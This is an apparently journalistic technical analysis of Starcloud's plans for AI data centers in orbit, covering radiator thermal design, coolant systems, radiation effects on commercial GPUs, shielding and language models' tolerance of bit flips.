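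Henninger lists another material, a silver-backed Teflon film, with a solar absorptivity of 0.09 and an emissivity of 0.88, which would give about 490 watts. But those values are for new film. NASA warns that ultraviolet light, cosmic rays and atomic oxygen (single oxygen atoms in the thin upper air) darken coatings during a mission, some of them "quite substantially," and tells engineers not to size a radiator from data-sheet values.

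How much sunlight degrades a radiator depends on its coating. One white paint in Henninger's collection, A-276, went from an absorptivity of 0.26 to 0.44 after ultraviolet exposure equal to 1,036 hours of sunlight. A satellite in constant sunlight would reach that exposure in about six weeks. At 20°C, a panel with one side facing the Sun would then absorb roughly as much heat as it emitted, so it could remove little or no heat from the satellite. Z-93 is much more durable, and samples showed very little change after 5.8 years in orbit. Starcloud would probably do better to accept Z-93P's higher starting absorptivity than to rely on a more reflective coating without a similar record.

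Cottingham sizes a radiator for the hottest conditions it will meet, with the coating as it will be at the end of the mission, so a new radiator will usually be larger than it needs to be. Feilden and colleagues' statement that cooling in space needs no spare capacity is therefore only partly true. Orbit has no weather, so a radiator there doesn't have to cope with the hottest days of the year, as a data center on the ground does.

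#### Heat from the solar arrays

Gilmore's *Spacecraft Thermal Control Handbook* points out that a radiator must also reject any heat it absorbs from other parts of the spacecraft. The solar arrays are the main concern because they are large and warm. An array at 50°C with an emissivity of 0.85 emits about 525 watts per square meter from each face. If it filled a tenth of the view from one side of a radiator, that side would absorb about 48 watts per square meter.

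The white paper's layout mostly avoids this. Two flat panels in the same plane can't radiate directly onto each other, so very little heat passes between them except through the structure that joins them. The drawback is that one side of the radiator has to face the Sun.

Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun would avoid absorbing the 123 watts of direct sunlight and raise the net figure to about 645 watts, minus whatever heat the radiator then picked up from the array. But the radiator would have to stand at right angles to the array, and would then either turn one face toward the Earth or face broadside into the thin air and increase the satellite's drag. Keeping the radiator and array in one plane is a reasonable choice, as long as the coating stays white.

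#### What the losses add up to

This table adds the corrections one at a time for a 200-kilowatt satellite with coolant at 20°C:

| Assumption | Net per m² | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|
| White paper's figure | 633 W | 320 m² |
| Earth's heat corrected | 522 W | 380 m² |
| Z-93P coating as well | 413 W | 480 m² |
| Panel surface 10 degrees below the coolant as well | 316 W | 630 m² |

The area in the last row is twice the white paper's. Turyshev calculates 2,500 square meters of radiator for each megawatt of computing, allowing for heat from the satellite's surroundings and its own surfaces. Starcloud-3 would then need 500 square meters, which is between the areas in the last two rows.

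Raising the coolant temperature to 60°C would more than make up for all of this. The radiator in the last row would shrink to about 260 square meters, smaller than the white paper's original figure. How hot the chips can run therefore matters more to Starcloud than the mistake in its calculation.

### The claim that cooling is impossible

*AI space datacenters are literally impossible* (2025), a blog post, calculates that a 2.24-megawatt data center would need 2,854 square meters of perfect radiator at 70°C, or a square about 53 meters on each side. That is large for a spacecraft but not impossible, although the post's title is typical of how many people have dismissed orbital data centers because of cooling. The calculation also counts only one face of the panel. If both faces radiated, the panel would need half that area, plus some extra to handle heat from the Sun and the Earth.

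In *Datacenters in space are a terrible, horrible, no good idea*, a former NASA engineer argues that data centers in orbit are "not going to work" because their chips are the opposite of the electronics that suit space. Much of that objection would apply even if cooling were easy.

In a more careful critique, the World Economic Forum (2026) uses the white paper's 633 watts per square meter to calculate that a 1-megawatt data center would need about 1,600 square meters of radiator, and calls the numbers "brutal." The corrected area is about 1,900 square meters. But the solar array for the same data center would cover around 3,700 square meters on the white paper's assumptions, or 5,640 by Turyshev's estimate. If Starcloud can unfold an array that large, there is little reason to reject the radiator because of its area alone.

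The same critique describes radiating heat as over 1,000 times slower than water cooling of AI chips on Earth, but this compares two different stages of cooling. Starcloud would also use liquid to take heat from the chips, where it is concentrated in a small area. The radiator does the job of a cooling tower, and it can release heat slowly per square meter as long as its total area is large enough.

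Forethought's analysis of May 2026 is the most detailed case that cooling is manageable. It assumes flat panels of carbon fiber with a white coating, cooled from both sides, and estimates what they would add to the cost of a data center in orbit:

| Scenario | Radiator temperature | Share of satellite mass | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20°C | 13% | 4.5% |
| Median | 40°C | 8% | about 2% |

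Forethought concludes that this is less than the $3 billion or so per gigawatt that it estimates data centers on the ground spend on cooling over a similar period. However, it uses the white paper's formula and repeats the mistake about the Earth's infrared. It also gives its AZ-93 coating an absorptivity of 0.09, while Modus Advanced's *AZ-93 White Thermal Control Paint* (2025), a supplier's guide, lists 0.15.

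Correcting both points reduces the net heat rejected from 633 to about 420 watts per square meter at 20°C, and from 866 to about 650 at 40°C. The radiators would have to be about 50% larger in the conservative scenario and a third larger in the median one. If their cost rises in proportion, it would still be under 7% of the total cost in the conservative scenario and under 3% in the median one. The conservative radiators would then cost about $3.3 billion per gigawatt, so the claim that cooling is cheaper in orbit would hold only in the median scenario. These corrections are too small to change Forethought's main conclusion that cooling is unlikely to be what stops orbital data centers.

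*AI Infrastructure in Space* (August 2026), a more recent engineering survey, gives a more cautious assessment, describing thermal management as a hidden constraint that is "often binding." It focuses more on changes in the heat load than on the average. A satellite's surroundings warm and cool during each orbit, with sharp jumps at eclipses, and the chips produce more heat when they are busy. The survey recommends software that shifts work between chips before any get too hot, instead of reacting once they reach a limit.

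Starcloud's orbit makes this easier for most of the year, since the satellites would stay in sunlight at a nearly constant distance from the Earth. It is harder during the eclipse season, when the radiators would lose both sunlight and heat from the GPUs about 15 times a day on the worst days. The cooling system would then have to survive cold as well as heat, and an average in watts per square meter is not enough to determine whether it would.

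Radiator weight is the larger uncertainty in the cost. Forethought assumes radiators far lighter than any that have flown at this scale, though engineers have tested panels of similar materials on the ground. In its worst case, radiators no better than the space station's 1990s design would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $3.5 billion at $100. Either amount is much larger than the cost added by correcting the white paper's arithmetic.

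## Coolant loops and deployable radiators

Starcloud-3 would have to reject almost three times as much heat as the main cooling system of the International Space Station, which can handle 70 kilowatts, according to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021). Starcloud wants the whole satellite, including the radiator, to weigh only 3 tons. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that about 70% of the company's engineering time goes into managing heat. The thermal team includes an engineer who worked on Europa Clipper, a NASA probe on its way to Jupiter.

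### From the chip to the radiator

In Starcloud's design, pumps push a liquid past a custom heat sink next to each GPU and out to a large radiator that unfolds in orbit. Starcloud-2 will be the first satellite to use this loop. (Starcloud-1 stored its heat in a material that melts, which can't work continuously.)

If the liquid cools by 30 degrees in the radiator, as Feilden and colleagues assumed, each kilogram of water carries away about 126 kilojoules, so a 200-kilowatt loop has to pump only 1.6 kilograms a second. On the space station, each 14-kilowatt radiator has two 275-watt pump units. At that ratio, Starcloud-3's pumps would use between 4 and 8 kilowatts, depending on whether one or both units ran. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) includes the cooling equipment in the satellite's 200 kilowatts, so the pumps would leave slightly less power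 for the chips.

By the same calculation, removing the 2024 design's 5 gigawatts of heat would take 40 tons of water every second, and some of it would have to travel more than a kilometer. Feilden and colleagues therefore proposed two-phase loops where practical, in which the liquid boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Boiling a kilogram of water takes about 19 times as much heat as warming it by 30 degrees, so the pumps move far less liquid. Inside the containers, they suggested either piping liquid directly to the chips or immersing whole servers in a fluid that boils on the hot surfaces. The immersion fluid would also have blocked some radiation.

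Boiling is harder to manage in orbit. Bubbles don't rise in weightlessness, so vapor can collect on a hot chip or get into a pump. The International Space Station's earlier plan, for Space Station Freedom, had three two-phase ammonia loops (liquid and vapor), but the final design has two loops in which the ammonia stays liquid, according to *International Space Station Alpha External Thermal Control System Overview* (1995).

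Starcloud seems to have made the same choice. Its debris report to the FCC describes a liquid that several pumps circulate at less than 2 atmospheres. This fits a loop without boiling, although some fluids boil at such low pressures. The low pressure rules out ammonia, which at 2 atmospheres stays liquid only below about −19°C. The station has to keep its ammonia at about 20 atmospheres. Lower pressure lets Starcloud use thinner, lighter tubes. The company gives up little by not boiling the coolant, because the liquid travels only tens of meters. Starcloud still hopes to build something like the original structure one day. Deutscher describes Starcloud-4 as a set of container-shaped modules with liquid-cooled servers, attached to a 2.5-square-mile solar array.

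### What the radiator would weigh

Johnston told SpaceNews that, per watt, Starcloud's radiator has about a tenth of the mass of the space station's and costs about a hundredth as much.

The station has two kinds of radiator. The kind that cools its solar power equipment weighs 741 kg, unfolds to 3.1 by 13.6 meters and rejects up to 14 kilowatts, according to NASA. That is 19 watts per kilogram, so a 200-kilowatt version would weigh 10.6 tons. Forethought uses a less favorable baseline. It estimates that light modern radiators could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, 13 to 28 times better than radiators of the station's era, which implies about 13 watts per kilogram for the old ones. Johnston has not said which baseline he used, and the choice makes a large difference:

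| Radiator | Watts per kg | Mass for 200 kW | Share of a 3-ton satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station's solar power radiator | 19 | 10.6 tons | 353% |
| Ten times lighter than that | 189 | 1.1 tons | 35% |
| Ten times lighter than Forethought's baseline | 130 | 1.5 tons | 51% |
| Forethought's light designs | 170–360 | 0.6–1.2 tons | 19–39% |

Even the 1.1-ton radiator would leave little weight to spare. The lightest solar array that Forethought considers would also weigh about 1.1 tons, and the computers would weigh another 0.5 tons at the white paper's figure of 100 tons per 40-megawatt container. That would leave around 0.4 tons for propulsion, lasers, structure and everything else. A 1.5-ton radiator would put the satellite over its planned weight before Starcloud added any of those.

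The pumps also have to be much lighter than the station's. Each of the station's main loops has a 354 kg pump module and can reject 35 kilowatts of heat. At that ratio, Starcloud-3 would need 2 tons of pump modules.

A hotter radiator needs less area, so it can meet the same total mass with less than a tenfold improvement in weight per square meter. The station's solar power radiator weighs 17.5 kg per square meter. At 20°C, Starcloud-3 would need 630 square meters after realistic losses, so a 1.1-ton radiator could weigh only 1.7 kg per square meter, a tenth of the station's figure. At 60°C, it would need 260 square meters and could weigh 4.1 kg per square meter, about a quarter of the station's figure.

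Johnston's claim is therefore plausible, especially for a hot radiator. Forethought's range supports it. Correcting Forethought's heat calculation would lower that range by a quarter to a third, to roughly 110 to 270 watts per kilogram, and the better reading of Johnston's claim, 189 watts per kilogram, is near the middle of the corrected range.

The cost claim is harder to check because Johnston gave no prices. Radiators cost about $3.30 per watt in Forethought's conservative scenario after correcting its heat calculation, or $660,000 for Starcloud-3. If that were a hundredth of the station's cost per watt, one of the station's 14-kilowatt radiators would have cost about $4.6 million. That seems low for hardware built in tiny numbers for a crewed station, so a hundredfold saving may not be very hard to achieve.

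### How hot to run it

Johnston wants to run the radiators as hot as possible, but he acknowledges that hot chips fail sooner. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions and similar processes speed up with temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical assumption for electronics, a chip at 80°C wears out about twice as fast as one at 70°C.

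The chips are also worth far more than the radiator. Lowering the coolant from 60°C to 50°C would increase the radiator's area by about 20%, to 310 square meters. At 4.1 kg per square meter, the extra area would weigh a little over 200 kg and cost about $110,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram. The computing hardware on the same satellite would cost around $5 million. If running 10 degrees cooler kept even 3% of that hardware from failing over five years, the larger radiator would probably be worth the extra launch cost. The main argument for running hot is that the satellite can carry very little extra weight.

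SpaceX seems to have chosen a hot radiator for AI1, its own computing satellite. It has 110 square meters of radiator for an average of 120 kilowatts of computing and a peak of 150, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. If the panels radiate from both sides and one side faces the Sun, their average temperature would have to be at least 63°C at average power and 79°C at peak power. Turning them edge-on to the Sun would lower the temperature needed at average power to about 55°C.

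#### Would a heat pump help?

A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot. In Johnston's example, the pump takes 60°C fluid from the chips and raises the radiator to 100°C. This increase from 333 K to 373 K makes each square meter of radiator emit (373/333)⁴ times as much heat, or 57% more.

But the pump needs power, and that power becomes heat which the radiator also has to reject. The least work that any heat pump can use, as a share of the heat it moves, is:

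(T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold = 40/333 = 12%

A real machine may need twice as much. This table shows what happens to a satellite with 200 kilowatts of chips, using the white paper's assumptions for the solar array:

| | No heat pump | Ideal heat pump | Real heat pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature in the radiator | 60°C | 100°C | 100°C |
| Power for the heat pump | 0 | 24 kW | 48 kW |
| Heat to reject | 200 kW | 224 kW | 248 kW |
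| Radiator area | 260 m² | 160 m² | 170 m² |
| Solar array area | 740 m² | 830 m² | 920 m² |
| Total area | 1,000 m² | 990 m² | 1,090 m² |

The real heat pump makes the radiator a third smaller, but the solar array grows by twice the area saved. If the satellite's total power stayed at 200 kilowatts, only 161 kilowatts would be available for the chips.

The comparison by weight is closer. At 4.1 kg per square meter, the smaller radiator saves about 350 kg. The extra solar array weighs 250 kg at Forethought's most optimistic estimate, or 530 kg if it is like the one on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite. The heat pump also adds weight, and its compressor, which has to run for five years without repair, could fail. If the radiator panels were as heavy as the space station's, the smaller radiator would save 1,500 kg and a heat pump would be well worth having. So if Starcloud's radiator is as light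 as Johnston says, the company probably doesn't need one. Feilden and colleagues also thought a design without a heat pump was workable.

#### A clue in the FCC filing

The figures in Starcloud's debris report fit a hot radiator better than a cool one, which may indicate the temperature the company plans to use. The report's area-to-mass ratio implies that a 3-ton satellite's largest face is about 1,300 square meters. A 60°C radiator would leave about 1,070 square meters of that for the solar array, enough for generous spare capacity as the cells age, while a 20°C radiator would leave about 700, less than even a new array needs.

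This is only an inference, and it assumes that the filing describes the 3-ton satellite. GeekWire reported that an earlier version of Starcloud-3 was to weigh 2 tons and supply 100 kilowatts. At the same ratio, that version would have a face of about 880 square meters, large enough for either radiator.

### The tests so far

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud had tested the cooling system in thermal and vacuum chambers "and it works." Such chambers let engineers test a radiator on the ground under the vacuum and temperature swings of orbit. In the interview SpaceNews published in May 2026, he said the radiator had been designed and mocked up and was "in testing now."

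Starcloud has published no data from these tests, such as the panel's weight, its temperature or how much heat it rejected. It has a commercial reason for secrecy. Johnston told McKinsey that the company has patented all the radiator designs it believes will work. Without data, the tenfold and hundredfold improvements are unverified company claims. The space station's engineers did describe their own chamber tests, in *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* (1996).

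The first test in orbit will be on the two Starcloud-2 satellites in 2027. At the weight Johnston claims, each would need about 42 kg of radiator for its 8 kilowatts. The flight should show whether the panels unfold, whether the coolant circulates properly in weightlessness, and whether the radiator is that light.

It will reveal less about size. A radiator for 8 kilowatts needs about 10 square meters at 60°C or 25 at 20°C, and the station's solar power radiators already cover 42 square meters each. Johnston says that going from Starcloud-2 to Starcloud-3 is "just scaling it up" and "pretty simple." That is probably too optimistic for a 25-fold increase, because the coolant would have to flow through longer tubes, the larger structure would bend more easily, and debris would have 25 times as much area to hit. Meanwhile, the company has raised its target for Starcloud-3 from 50 watts per kilogram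 to 67.

### Pumps, leaks and punctures

When an ammonia pump on the space station failed in 2010, astronauts replaced it during spacewalks, according to Tate's *International Space Station's Cooling System*. Nobody will replace a failed pump on Starcloud's satellite, but the company plans to carry several, so the satellite may survive losing one. If they all stopped, the GPUs would have to shut down within seconds. Even if 100 kg of water kept mixing, 200 kilowatts of heat would warm it by about half a degree every second.

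Feilden and colleagues expected a cooling system to last 15 years, as the station's designers did. Starcloud-3's cooling system needs to last only about five, so wear is less of a concern.

During an eclipse, the radiators could get too cold. With the GPUs off, a radiator that weighs 4.1 kg per square meter would drop below 0°C in about five minutes and reach roughly −60°C by the end of the longest eclipse. This estimate leaves out heat stored in the coolant and computers, which would slow the cooling. The station's engineers had to plan for surroundings as cold as −103°C, and ammonia freezes at −78°C, so the station uses electric heaters and a valve that lets warm ammonia bypass the radiators. Starcloud will probably need a similar valve and a coolant with a low freezing point, since its small batteries could not power large heaters.

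#### A leak without a puncture

In September 2008, photographs of the station showed that the metal skin of one radiator panel had peeled away. *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function* (Rodriguez and Morton, 2026) explains that NASA engineers traced the damage to a probable flaw in a coolant tube. Gas or ammonia leaked into the panel's honeycomb core and built up pressure until the skin tore. As little as 9 grams of nitrogen would have been enough. NASA emptied the radiator and didn't use it again until January 2025.

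Starcloud's low coolant pressure should help limit damage from a leak. In NASA's tests, the honeycomb began to fail at 1.4 to 2.7 atmospheres, so a leak from a loop at under 2 atmospheres might not damage a similar panel. But only X-rays or helium leak tests of the raw tubing could have found the station's flaw. Starcloud would have to do such inspections quickly and cheaply to build 100 satellites a week.

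#### Debris

Small debris and micrometeoroids have hit every radiator on the station, but Rodriguez and Morton report that no strike has yet caused a leak. The tubes are only about 3 mm wide and sit inside aluminum channels that act as armor. This is encouraging for Starcloud, but its satellites would fly in orbits with more debris, and a much lighter radiator has less metal to spare for armor. The fleet would also be a far bigger target. The station has ten of these radiators, while 88,000 satellites with 260 square meters of radiator each would have almost 23 square kilometers in total.

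Starcloud told the FCC that each satellite has less than a 1% chance of a small-debris collision that would prevent its disposal. The risk to the computers could be higher, because a punctured coolant tube might end a satellite's working life but leave its propulsion intact. The satellite could then still leave orbit, so the collision would not count toward the 1%.

A 1 mm hole in a tube of water at 2 atmospheres would leak about 30 liters an hour, so the satellite would have to close off the damaged section quickly. The station's radiators each have two separate flow paths with valves for this purpose, and Notebookcheck reports that AI1 will have redundant loops and debris shielding. Starcloud will probably need the same protection, which would add weight.

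Escaped coolant could be a hazard to other spacecraft. Starcloud told the FCC that its satellites will contain liquids that would persist as droplets if released. These liquids are more likely to be the coolant than the propellant, which is water-based and would eventually evaporate. The FCC asks applicants with such liquids to explain how long the droplets would stay in orbit and how well the satellite contains the liquids, but Starcloud's one-sentence answer doesn't explain either.

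#### Unfolding

A radiator is harder to unfold than a solar array because liquid has to cross the folds. Each panel in the International Space Station's solar power radiators is about 6 square meters. At that size, Starcloud-3 would need about 43 panels, and the joints between them would have to bend without leaking. Larger panels would mean fewer joints, but they would have to fit through Starship's narrow slot. If only half the radiator opened, the satellite could run only about half its chips.

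## Protecting commercial chips from radiation

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud spends about 30% of its engineering time on making the chips reliable in orbit and the rest on heat. He considers radiation the bigger threat to the business, because chips that fail even slightly more often than on Earth could cancel out the savings on energy.

### Where the radiation comes from

At Starcloud's altitudes, most of the dose comes from protons in the inner Van Allen belt. Earth's magnetic field is slightly off-center, so the belt dips lowest over South America and the South Atlantic. A satellite crossing this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, encounters far more protons than elsewhere at the same altitude.

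The Sun adds bursts of protons during eruptions. Galactic cosmic rays, which come from outside the solar system, are rare but extremely energetic atomic nuclei, ranging from hydrogen to iron and heavier elements. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the particles from both sources near the equator but lets them in near the poles. Starcloud's satellites would pass close to both poles on every orbit, so they would be hit by more of these particles than a satellite that stays near the equator.

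Engineers measure the total dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, describe Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for computing satellites in the same kind of orbit. They estimate a dose of about 150 rads a year behind 10 mm of aluminum. Forethought applies that figure to an altitude of 550 km, but Google's example constellation flies at 650 km. Since trapped protons increase about tenfold for every 300 km, the difference matters for Starcloud:

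| Altitude | Dose per year | Dose over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 600 km | 100–220 rads | 500–1,100 rads |
| 850 km | 700–1,500 rads | 3,500–7,500 rads |

Forethought's own estimate for 800 km is 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so the dose at 850 km may be near the top of this range or above it. Other estimates are hard to reconcile with these. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* gives only 1,000 rads a year behind 20 mm of water and aluminum at 1,600 km, which is much deeper in the belt. Turyshev gives a range for low orbits because the dose depends so much on the shape of the shielding and the Sun's activity. Starcloud would need to model the dose for its own satellite and orbit.

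### What radiation does to a server

As a chip's total ionizing dose builds up, radiation leaves electric charge in its insulating layers, which makes transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage. Modern processors resist this better than older ones because their thinnest insulating layers trap less charge. Protons also knock atoms in the chip out of place, as they do in solar cells.

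In a single-event effect, a particle crossing the chip leaves a trail of loose charge that can flip a bit, freeze a circuit or start a lasting short circuit, called a latch-up. Flipped bits and frozen circuits waste computing time, while a latch-up can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* therefore counts correctable faults as lost output and destructive ones as lost hardware.

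The parts of a GPU server have different weaknesses:

| Part | Accumulated dose | Single particles |
|---|---|---|
| Processor logic | Little effect at expected doses | Wrong results, crashes |
| Memory | Errors start at lower doses than in logic | Flipped bits |
| Flash storage | Stored charge leaks away, corrupting data | Flipped bits, frozen controllers |
| Power delivery | Voltages drift | Transistors can burn out |

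In 2024, Feilden and colleagues identified storage and power delivery as the sensitive parts. Johnston has since told Sequoia Capital that solid-state drives and power delivery may need more attention, and that the H100 has been "extremely resilient" in orbit.

Replacing only the weak parts with hardened ones would help, but it isn't always possible. Wilcox, Joplin and Berg (2023), in *Single-Event Effects Response of 96- and 176-Layer 3D NAND Flash Memories*, tested commercial flash with protons and heavy ions, partly because few hardened memories have enough capacity. They focused on detecting and recovering from chip freezes. Hardened power transistors do exist, but NASA still ran its own heavy-ion tests on one instead of relying on the manufacturer.

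### Why Starcloud uses commercial chips

Hardened chips use special materials, larger transistors or duplicate circuits to withstand radiation. Johnston told McKinsey that they are extremely expensive and at least 100 times less powerful than the best commercial chips.

That factor depends on which chips he is comparing. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that SpaceX's Starlink satellites use a hardened version of AMD's Versal chip. One model in that family performs up to about 130 trillion simple operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of the H100's nearly 2,000 trillion. The Vera Rubin module has up to 25 times the H100's computing power, which would make it more than 300 times as powerful as that Versal model. Johnston's figure is therefore fair for the chips Starcloud hopes to fly, and the same study agrees that hardening is "not an option" for cheap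 computing in orbit.

Starcloud would also gain little from a chip that could survive for decades, since customers will want newer hardware by the end of a satellite's five-year life.

### Starcloud's tests on the ground

In May 2026 Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud's engineers had completed three rounds of proton tests on chips at a cyclotron in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one round of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. He told Sequoia Capital there had been two rounds at Knoxville, so the third probably came later. He did not name the Knoxville facility, but ProNova Solutions' *Radiation Effects Testing* advertises a proton beam there for this kind of work.

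Johnston says the tests simulate five years of radiation in 24 hours, which isn't unusually fast. Berkeley Lab says its beam can reproduce years of exposure in hours. A dose of 750 rads in a day is about half a rad a minute, and the slowest beam in Google's tests delivered four times that rate.

Starcloud has not published its test results. Asked whether anything had surprised him, Johnston said "a few things" and called the findings core intellectual property. Outsiders don't know how many chips the engineers tested, which parts failed or at what dose, so they can't tell how much the tests support the design.

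#### What a day in a beam can show

A fast test works well for counting single-event effects. Each particle acts on its own, so a thousand protons should cause about as many bit flips in a minute as in a month. The test can also show whether software detects the faults and recovers. If anything, the test may be too harsh, because a second bit can flip in the same piece of memory before the system has repaired the first.

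Beam testing is less reliable for gradual damage. Some circuits recover between doses in orbit but do not have time to recover in a beam, so the test makes them look worse than they are. Certain older types of transistor, still common in voltage regulators, are damaged more by a slow dose than by a fast one, so a power supply could pass a 24-hour test and still fail in its third year in orbit. A day in a beam also cannot reproduce five years of heat and repeated eclipses.

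The kind of particle also matters, because a heavy nucleus leaves a much denser trail of charge than a proton. An iron nucleus deposits about 26², or 676, times as much energy along its path as a proton at the same speed. The National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* (2018) rates one Texas facility's protons, which have energies of 10 to 50 million electronvolts (MeV), as "ineffective" for revealing destructive single-event effects. Starcloud's heavy-ion round at Brookhaven is therefore valuable, though it was only one of four.

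Sample size is probably the biggest limitation. If ten chips all survived a simulated five years, the true failure rate over that time could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 chips with no failures. Engineers can learn more from each chip by exposing it to several lifetimes' worth of particles, but only until the accumulated dose starts to damage it.

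Future flights may supply a larger sample. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, the space system that SpaceX will use, has 72 GPUs and is due to launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). One system would hold more GPUs than the 59-chip test needs, but the full five-year result would not arrive until 2032.

### What Google measured

Google's engineers have published the most useful results so far. They used 67 MeV protons from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to test Trillium, one of Google's AI chips (called tensor processing units, or TPUs), and the AMD server that controls it.

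The team kept the heat sinks on so that the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam at the chip from below. The protons lost some energy passing through the metal case, a second heat sink and the circuit board. While the beam was on, the chip ran memory tests, computing tests and a complete AI model. The memory tests recorded errors and carried on, but the computing tests and the AI model stopped at the first serious error, which gave the team a dose for each failure.

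Memory was the most sensitive to accumulated radiation. Trillium uses high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, as Nvidia's data-center GPUs also do. This memory showed irregularities after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads that Google expects over five years. All the other tests kept running up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team gave a single chip.

This is reassuring for a satellite at 600 km, but at 850 km a Starcloud satellite with the same shielding would reach 2,000 rads in 16 months to three years. The memory might keep working well beyond that point, since irregularities are not permanent failures, but it would no longer have the comfortable margin in Google's paper.

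The team also measured how often single particles caused trouble. This table converts the results into yearly rates:

| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year at 150 rads | Events per year at 850 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 | 41–88 |
| Memory error that the chip could not correct | 44 rads | 3.4 | 16–34 |
| Crash of the host server | about 210 rads | 0.7 | 3–7 |
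| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 0.1–0.3 |

Google's chip is not an Nvidia GPU, and the paper reports only proton tests. The results can be a rough guide to bit flips but are weak evidence about latch-ups from heavy cosmic rays.

Most other recent tests involve smaller devices. In May 2025, Aitech exposed its S-A2300 space computer to 10,000 rads of gamma rays, and its GPU and storage kept working, according to Space Daily. At 2,815 rads a minute, that dose takes less than four minutes. Gamma rays also test only the effects of accumulated dose. Texas A&M (2025), which runs a heavy-ion beam, similarly notes that X-rays can't fully reproduce conditions in space.

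The G-RADNEXT Workshop's *Session Program* (2025) lists a talk on Nvidia's small Jetson Orin processor, which engineers shielded and exposed to proton and heavy-ion beams. *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025) examines how protons crash the operating system on commercial processors. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes proton tests of a small AI accelerator on a programmable AMD chip.

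NASA tested GPUs earlier. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes tests of a gaming card with 200 MeV protons, and the tether study reports that none of the GPUs in NASA's tests failed permanently at doses up to 6,000 rads. But a gaming card has a much smaller chip than an H100 and a different kind of memory, so Google's paper is still the closest published guide to how a data-center GPU would behave.

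### How much shielding can do

A shield absorbs particles' energy before they reach the chip. Ten millimeters of aluminum stops protons below about 48 MeV. Stopping a 100 MeV proton takes about 37 mm, and stopping a 200 MeV proton takes more than 120 mm. Many cosmic rays would pass through any of these thicknesses, and some would hit atoms in the shield and produce a spray of new particles.

The first few millimeters of shielding therefore provide most of the benefit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the radiation remaining behind 10 mm is mainly penetrating protons and cosmic rays. More metal would further reduce the accumulated dose, but it would be much less effective against the energetic particles that cause latch-ups.

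#### Why a small satellite needs more shielding

In 2024, Feilden and colleagues allowed 1 kg of shielding per kilowatt of computing. They reasoned that larger containers need less shielding per computer, because the shielding covers the surface while the computers fill the volume. Doubling the length of every side makes the surface area four times as large and the volume eight times as large, so each computer needs half as much shielding.

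This worked well for the 40-megawatt containers in the original plan. A cylinder 8 meters across and 19 meters long would hold each container's 300 racks and leave half the space for other equipment. Its surface would be about 580 square meters, so the 40-ton budget would allow 26 mm of aluminum all around.

A 200-kilowatt satellite has a two-hundredth of the computing power. At the same density and shape, it would be about 5.8 times smaller in each direction (the cube root of 200), and so would have 5.8 times as much surface per kilowatt. The table shows what 10 mm of aluminum, at 27 kg per square meter, would weigh:

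| Computer housing | Surface | Shield mass | Shielding per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-megawatt container | 580 m² | 15.6 tons | 0.4 kg |
| 200 kW at the same density | 17 m² | 460 kg | 2.3 kg |
| 200 kW in a cube, with racks shrunk to a third | 5.5 m² | 150 kg | 0.75 kg |

At the size in the table's second row, the 2024 budget would allow only 4.4 mm of aluminum. Using 10 mm would add 260 kg to the budget, well over half of the roughly 400 kg that Starcloud-3 has left after its solar array, radiator and computers.

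Packing the hardware more tightly would solve most of this. Kyber Galaxy takes up a third of the space of the ground version. If Starcloud's hardware shrank as much, a 10 mm shield could fit within the original allowance. Forethought seems to assume tight packing too, since its 20 mm shell weighs only about 400 kg. Launching that shell at $500 per kilogram would cost about $200,000, while the chips inside are worth some $9 million.

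Starcloud's change from huge containers to small satellites makes shielding harder but not impractical. A flat housing that fits through Starship's slot would need more shielding than a cube. But the coolant and metal heat sinks would block some radiation, and Starcloud could put extra metal only over the memory, storage and power circuits.

### Do language models shrug off bit flips?

Johnston argues that GPU workloads tolerate bit flips because the workloads are already random. He told Sequoia Capital that if you ask ChatGPT twice for a poem about space, it will write two different poems of the same quality, and a bit flip might produce a third.

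The argument is flawed because random sampling and random bit flips affect a language model's output differently. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then usually draws one at random. Both poems are good because the model calculated those probabilities correctly. A bit flip can change the probabilities, and the model may then produce nonsense.

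How much a bit flip matters depends largely on which bit flips. Many models store numbers in 16 bits, five of which set the number's scale. If a particle flips the least significant bit of 0.5, the number becomes 0.5005, and the model will almost certainly give the same answer. If it flips the highest of the five scale bits, 0.5 becomes 32,768.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested this by corrupting three language models as they worked on 13 kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. They switched off random sampling so that, without a fault, the same prompt would always give the same answer. Some errors still faded as they passed through the models, especially errors in the early layers. Johnston is therefore right that models can absorb many flips, but his explanation is wrong. The tolerance remained without random sampling, so it comes from how the models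 calculate.

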